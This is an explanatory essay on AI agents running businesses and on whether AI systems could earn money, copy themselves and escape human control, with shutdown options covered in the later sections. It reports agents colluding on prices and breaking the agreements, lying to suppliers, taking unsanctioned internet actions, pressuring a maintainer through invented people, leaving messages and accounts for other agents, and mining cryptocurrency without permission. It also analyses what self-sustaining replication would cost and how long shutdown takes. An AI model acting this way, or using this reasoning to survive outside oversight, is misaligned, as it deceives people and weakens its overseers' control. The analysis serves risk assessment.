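Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. The café brought in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) before expenses in its first two weeks, which PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* treats as a success. But by June, its starting money of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) had shrunk to 18,486, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

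Some of that money probably went toward starting the business. The lease required a $13,000 deposit, which would account for nearly half the fall if it came out of Mona's budget. The early revenue may also overstate demand. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffee vouchers to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it. At least the start-up was paying for publicity, and the two deals made up about 27% of the published total if it includes both.

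Mona missed its main wholesaler's order deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders elsewhere. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and took a booking for a 150-person event without telling the staff. Andon Labs replaced Google's Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 during the trial. A barista noticed that Mona began checking stock much more closely, but most of the menu was unavailable when Nextgov's reporter visited.

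Identity checks were another obstacle. Many Swedish services require BankID, an electronic identity issued to people, so Mona needed its staff to deal with those services. Mona could apply to the police for an outdoor seating permit without BankID, and obtained it after they returned its first application, which included a sketch of a street the agent had never seen. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that such experiments waste the time of people who never agreed to take part, including suppliers who received emails headed "EMERGENCY" when Mona wanted to correct an order. The café's accounts do not include the time these people spent.

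### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which many models can attempt the same task. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model $500 and a vending machine for one simulated year. The model has to:

- find suppliers on the internet and negotiate with them by email
- order goods, stock the machine and set prices
- deal with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds
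- pay a fee of $2 a day, or lose the machine if it misses more than ten days in a row

The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, usually averaged over five runs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

No human score exists, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's result. The record has risen by about $822 a month, and at that rate a model would need almost five years to reach the estimate. It could take much less, because progress comes in jumps. For example, GPT-6 Astra beat the previous record by over $4,300.

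### When the rivals are also agents

In another version, called Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other and trade, but each is scored separately. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for three models in both versions:

| Model | Balance when alone | Balance in competition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 27% lower |
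| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 25% lower |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 12% lower |

All three made less money when they had to compete. A model's score without competitors is therefore a poor guide to what it would earn against human businesses that use the same model.

Competing agents can also try to protect their profits by agreeing on prices. In an Arena game reported in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50. Once its rivals agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the lower price the next day. Sol then complained to the game's managers and asked them to punish Opus 5. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors, Sol broke two, and the third model, Kimi K3, broke one.

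The price-fixing agreement did not last because each member gained by cheating, as in many human cartels. But Opus 5 proposed or joined such agreements in all six of its games. Real firms can be fined for fixing prices, and an owner whose agent did this could be liable. Opus 5.5, however, considered collusion about 30 times in September and rejected it every time.

### Why simulated profits are too high

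The simulated business has very low costs. It employs nobody and pays $2 a day for its location, while Andon Market's rent is about $250 a day. AI fees are also modest, at $810 for a simulated year with GPT-6 Astra, about 5% of its final balance, and $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

Finding customers is also much easier in the simulation. Sales there depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week, so the agent doesn't need to advertise. A new web shop has to attract its visitors, which may be harder than anything the agent has to do in the simulation.

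Dishonesty is also probably more profitable in the simulation than it would be in reality. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old supplier's prices. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. Only the bank balance counts towards the score, so damage to a company's reputation matters only if it affects sales within the year. A real supplier could stop deliveries or sue, and customers who are refused refunds can complain to their banks.

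The gap between simulation and reality may shrink as real businesses adopt better models. Andon Market opened with a model well behind the ones now leading the simulation, and its founders plan to keep upgrading the model. But a business run by a better model would still need customers and a product worth selling.

### Businesses that exist only online

There is less evidence on the kinds of business that would use large numbers of domain names. In 2025, AI Village, a public experiment in which agents pursue goals online, had four agents run competing merchandise shops. The agents opened shops and made sales, but even the winner's profit was in the low hundreds of dollars. Some customers probably came from the experiment's own audience, so the sales are weak evidence that strangers wanted the products.

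Results for content sites are also poor. The 20 sites that SE Ranking's staff filled with AI articles received fewer than one visit from Google per article over 16 months. There doesn't seem to be any published comparison of agents and people in domain trading.

The most optimistic claims come from founders of companies that sell agents. Polsia, a one-person company, charges customers $50 a month and 20% of revenue for agents that build and run online businesses for them. Its founder says in Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K* that the company reached a run rate of almost $800,000 within two months of launch. A run rate projects recent income over a full year, so Polsia had not yet earned that amount.

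More importantly, the figure describes Polsia's income, not its customers' profits. About 1,330 customers paying $50 a month would produce an annual run rate of $800,000 even if none of their businesses ever sold anything. Selling agents to hopeful entrepreneurs may be a good business for Polsia, but that doesn't show that the agents are good at running businesses.

Suppose a Polsia customer has an agent-run shop selling goods that cost half their selling price. After Polsia takes its 20%, the shop keeps 30% of revenue, so it needs sales of about $167 a month to cover the subscription, before spending anything on advertising. If each $30 sale requires $10 of advertising, the shop loses a dollar on every sale, and selling more increases the loss.

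### Visitors who stay with the assistant

AI companies can take business from websites without running a shop or buying a domain name. When an assistant answers a question about removing a wine stain, the user may never visit the cleaning site the answer came from.

The Pew Research Center measured this effect using the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. These people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of Google visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked on a link within the summary in only 1% of the visits where one appeared. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google tends to show them for questions that a few sentences can answer, and people might have clicked less on those anyway.

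Ahrefs tried to allow for this by comparing searches that have summaries with similar searches that don't. In early 2026, it estimated that a summary reduced clicks on the first result by 58%, up from its estimate of 34.5% a year earlier. The 58% drop applies only to searches that show a summary, not to all of a website's traffic from Google.

In January 2026, the Reuters Institute published data from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers. Total visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third between November 2024 and November 2025. This measure is closer to what publishers care about, but other causes also affect it. For example, news sites had unusually many readers in November 2024 because of the United States presidential election.

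Google disputes that its search engine is sending fewer visitors to websites overall. Its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks from search results to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. She said some sites were losing visitors while others, such as forums and video sites, were gaining them. Google published no figures, so nobody outside the company can check her claim. It could be true even if the reported losses are real, because gains at some sites could offset losses at others.

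In response, Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in September 2025, and large news companies have sold AI companies licences to use their articles. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and testing a system that lets sites charge for access. Blocking may help against crawlers that serve only AI assistants, but publishers complain that Google uses the same crawler for its ordinary results and its AI summaries, so blocking it would remove their sites from both.

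The European Commission began investigating that complaint in December 2025, and a month later the UK's competition authority proposed that Google let publishers keep their content out of AI summaries without leaving its search results. Such a rule would help small sites more than licensing would, because they have too little content for an AI company to negotiate over.

### Who gains in each trade

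**Registrars** can use agents to answer customers, investigate abuse reports and maintain their software. They still need accreditation from ICANN, contracts with registries and customers who trust them not to lose a name. Selling to agents may cut their profits, as the iwantmyname co-founder expects, partly because an agent has no reason to buy extra services it doesn't need. Cheap registrars with good APIs should gain customers, and people who buy names should get much of the saving.

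**Domain investors** make small profits, so the cost of an agent matters. In the earlier example, an investor who dropped the 300 weakest of 1,000 names made $1,181 a year. If running an agent cost as much as a simulated year of vending, the profit would fall to $1,077 with GPT-6 Sol and $371 with GPT-6 Astra, unless the agent also improved sales. Who gets the good names still depends on money and registry connections, and when agents compete, most of the gain goes to the sellers.

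**Search marketers** are probably more exposed, because much of what they sell is text, keyword research and reports, which agents can produce cheaply. Clients can use the same agents themselves, which should push prices down. Marketers with good contacts at respected sites or a record of results still have something to sell. Search marketers may also find work making products attractive to shopping agents. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab tested 17 such agents and found that the order of products, ratings, prices and small nudges affected their choices far more than people's.

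**Small web publishers** save on writing but lose visitors. Suppose a site gets 100,000 visits a month from Google, earns two cents from each, and spends $1,000 on articles, leaving a profit of $1,000. If it loses a third of its visits, as the news sites did, its profit falls to $333. Using AI to halve the cost of the articles would raise that to only $833. AI-written articles are also the kind that an assistant can most easily replace. Publishers with original information or readers who come directly to the site are better protected, although an assistant can summarise original information too.

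In the trials, any profit would have belonged to the agent's owner. Andon Labs held the leases, employed the staff, and could replace the model or close the business at any time. The company that supplied the model was paid whether or not the business made a profit. At Andon Market, Anthropic received about as much in model fees as the shop took in from customers.

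## Could domains and online income let an AI system keep running without human control?

An AI system using a cheap model might be able to cover its own running costs for a while, but no published case seems to show one doing so without a person's help. In tests, agents have been better at getting money and computing power than at keeping copies of themselves running. Domain names would play only a small part, because a system could earn money, spend it and copy itself without one, and a registrar can suspend any name it buys.

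### The argument

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how an AI system could end up unsupervised, either because somebody releases it that way on purpose or because an agent built to serve users escapes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drawing on METR's work on "rogue replication", says the system would then have to earn money, acquire computing power, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt as people changed their defences. It would probably also need accounts under invented or stolen identities.

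One reason to expect this behaviour is instrumental convergence, the idea that money and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so very different systems might pursue them. But the argument doesn't depend on this idea. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider systems whose developers simply tell them to survive or make money. They set out two conditions for such a system to last. The first is that it pays its way:

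expected income ≥ cost of the model + tools + servers + payment fees + failed attempts

A system that meets this condition no longer needs a sponsor, but the company that hosts it can still shut it down, however much money it has. To get around this, it would have to run copies with several hosts and replace the ones it loses:

rate at which new copies start > rate at which people shut copies down

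Qu and colleagues consider self-supporting AI agents possible in the near term, though they acknowledge little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. They argue that an agent doesn't need to be good at business in general, because one profitable niche or occasional good periods may be enough. This is plausible, but the agent would need savings to get through the bad periods, since a hosting company that isn't paid soon switches off the server.

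*The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that copies that are better at hiding or earning money would gradually replace the others. This requires the copies to differ. Identical copies with identical instructions tend to make the same mistakes, and one defence may stop them all. A system could rewrite its own instructions or code, but Qu and colleagues note that such changes can make agents worse at things they could already do.

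### Which steps need a domain name?

| Step | Does it need a domain name? |
|---|---|
| Earn money | Yes for its own website; no for freelance work, trading or publishing on somebody else's platform |
| Pay for computing power | No, an account or a digital wallet is enough |
| Open accounts | Usually not, because free email services provide an address |
| Start copies on other servers | No |
| Keep the copies in touch | No, although a name makes it easier |
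| Come back after a shutdown | No, although a name lets customers find the new server |

A domain name is most useful to an AI system that has to move between servers. If a host closes its server, the system can rent another and update the domain's DNS settings, and customers and other copies of the system will find it at the same address. However, if the registrar suspends the domain, everything that relies on it stops working.

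A .com domain name costs only about $11 a year, and identity checks at registration are weak, so an AI system that could afford a server could probably also get a domain name.

### Tests of the separate skills

AISI measures some of these skills with RepliBench, a set of 20 tests published in 2025. One test is to pass financial services' identity checks, and another is to buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models reached more than 60% by summer 2025.

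A system would have to complete several such tasks in a row. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four tasks, it would complete all four in 13% of attempts. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 75%, but only if no failure led somebody to block the remaining attempts.

The models did best at the stages of obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves to a new machine and keep their access to it. AISI concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would also have to avoid detection. It did not yet have evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

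Those results are more than a year old, and AI systems have since become better at copying themselves in tests. In 2026 the research group Palisade instructed agents to break into other computers and start working copies of themselves there. The best models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. One agent left copies in four countries. Anthropic's models reached 81% and OpenAI's reached 33%, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

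The test was easier than reality because Palisade chose the target computers and gave them weak defences. Models such as Claude have no access to their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so they installed a freely available model instead of copying themselves. A security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* says that sending about 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every copy would be very noticeable.

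Small models would be harder to spot. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on whether models could spread across poorly secured devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security barriers removed. Anthropic estimated that small models could complete the sequence by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

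Such a system would not need an income or a domain name, because device owners would unknowingly pay for its electricity. It would also spread slowly, perhaps taking days to double its number of copies. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* stresses that the experiments did not show an autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

### What agents have done unasked

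In several tests in 2026, agents opened accounts or used other people's systems without permission. The best-documented case is a cyber-security exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. An agent also left behind accounts and files with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them. A self-sustaining system would need resources that stay useful after the run that created them ends, and these accounts are a small example.

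AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the AI companies' filters against cyber attacks. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and could not say how far the agents treated the situation as fictional.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an Anthropic test in which Mythos 5 needed an account on a software library. The account required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money for the phone number, then found a free email provider and finished signing up. The software it published ran on 15 real computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic had told the model that it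 had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

OpenAI's agents found ways to communicate without a website of their own. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an agent used public text-sharing and file-sharing sites to keep track of its work between sessions. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI's agents also left messages for one another on at least ten other websites, including a chemistry teacher's. The agents used comment and editing functions open to anyone, so this was closer to spam than hacking.

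IST finds that in the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents it analysed, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. It also judges that the agents were trying to finish their tasks and had no broader goal. None of the agents is reported to have built a lasting business or a collection of domain names.

Another test shows how much such agents still depend on whoever pays for them. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside company's machine during an exercise and collected passwords. ITPro reports that it stopped when it reached Anthropic's limit on how much text it could process.

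In December 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba described an experimental agent that came closer to seeking an income. Live Science reports that it left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining rarely earns enough to pay for rented computers, so it mostly makes sense on machines that somebody else pays for.

### Would the income cover the computing?

The best documented income from ordinary online work in Qu and colleagues' review is small. An agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to a LinkedIn post by the person who built it. At that rate, it would make about $867 a month.

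Running costs depend mainly on the model. MiniMax, which makes open models, claims that one of its models can run for about $1 an hour. Renting the hardware for a large open model costs far more. Such a model typically needs about eight data-centre processors, and the table assumes that each rents for $2 or $4 an hour:

| Way of running the model | Cost for 730 hours (one month) | Share that $867 would cover |
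|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's claimed cost of $1 an hour | $730 | 119% |
| Eight processors at $2 an hour each | $11,680 | 7% |
| Eight processors at $4 an hour each | $23,360 | 4% |

With the cheap model, the agent would have $137 a month left for everything else. This is probably optimistic, because the income estimate is based on a single week and the cost estimate comes from the company selling the model. The 20 AI-written websites in SE Ranking's experiment would have earned much less, about $14 in 16 months, assuming one cent per visit from Google.

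A server with eight processors can do many jobs at once, so an AI system could spread the cost over several businesses. At the lower rental price, the system would need about 14 blogs as profitable as the one in the LinkedIn post. But 14 similar blogs would compete for some of the same readers, and a platform that recognised one as spam might remove the rest.

Other kinds of work might pay better. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to an acceptable standard, though newer models would probably do better. The agent-run shops had larger revenues, but people signed the leases and restocked the shelves.

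Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, is an exception. It became a millionaire on paper after admirers sent it a joke currency inspired by its posts. Its wealth came from publicity that few later agents could expect to receive, and its creator continued to supervise it. Qu and colleagues add that most similar projects also rely on joke currencies, which makes them vulnerable to changes in a platform's rules.

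Crime could bring in much more money for an AI system than better blogging. The people who diverted MyEtherWallet's visitors in 2018 stole about $150,000 in two hours, enough to rent eight processors at $2 an hour each for more than a year. A system willing and able to steal on that scale would not need a steady business, but its thefts would give the victims and the police a strong reason to look for it.

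### Shutting it down

People could intervene at several points:

| Measure | Who can take it | Time to take effect, once they decide | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the domain name | Registrar or registry | Minutes to hours, while stored DNS answers expire | The server, the money and any other names |
| Freeze the money | Bank, payment company or issuer of a digital currency | Often minutes | Anything already paid for, and currencies without an issuer, such as Bitcoin |
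| Close the server | Hosting company | Minutes | Copies with other hosts |
| Block access to the model | AI company or reseller | Minutes | Systems that run a downloaded model |

Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet. But the company that issues USDC, the digital dollar that Namefi accepts for domain names, can freeze any USDC in a wallet. A system could keep its savings in Bitcoin instead, though it could spend them directly in fewer places.

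Most of the delay comes before anyone decides to act. AISI stopped its agents within about an hour of discovering their unsanctioned behaviour, which had begun three days earlier. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted four and a half days. Registrars can be much slower, and they never suspend most of the domain names on security blocklists.

How long a copy survives matters because it has to earn enough to pay for its replacement before people shut it down. Suppose a copy earns $200 a week, costs $1 an hour to run and survives for ten days. It earns $286 and spends $240, which leaves $46 to start another. If it survives for 60 days, it has $274 left. A new business would probably earn very little in its first ten days, so shutting copies down that quickly might be enough to stop them from multiplying. If several copies share a wallet or publish similar pages, people may also be able to find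 and stop them together.

Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make such systems rarer but can't rule them out, because they can spread across companies and countries. The history of criminal networks run by people supports this. Avalanche, a network that hosted phishing and malware, operated from 2009 until 2016, when an international police operation seized or blocked more than 800,000 domain names. Emotet, a network of infected computers, appeared in 2014. Police took over its servers in January 2021, but it was back by November.

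These criminals had advantages that an AI system would lack at first, such as experience, contacts and real identities. They also didn't need expensive processors. A system running a large model would have to rent or steal specialised hardware, which limits where it can hide. A small model spreading across home devices would be more like Emotet. It would pay no rent and have no single host, so people would have to find and clean the infected devices, and suspending a domain name might make no difference.
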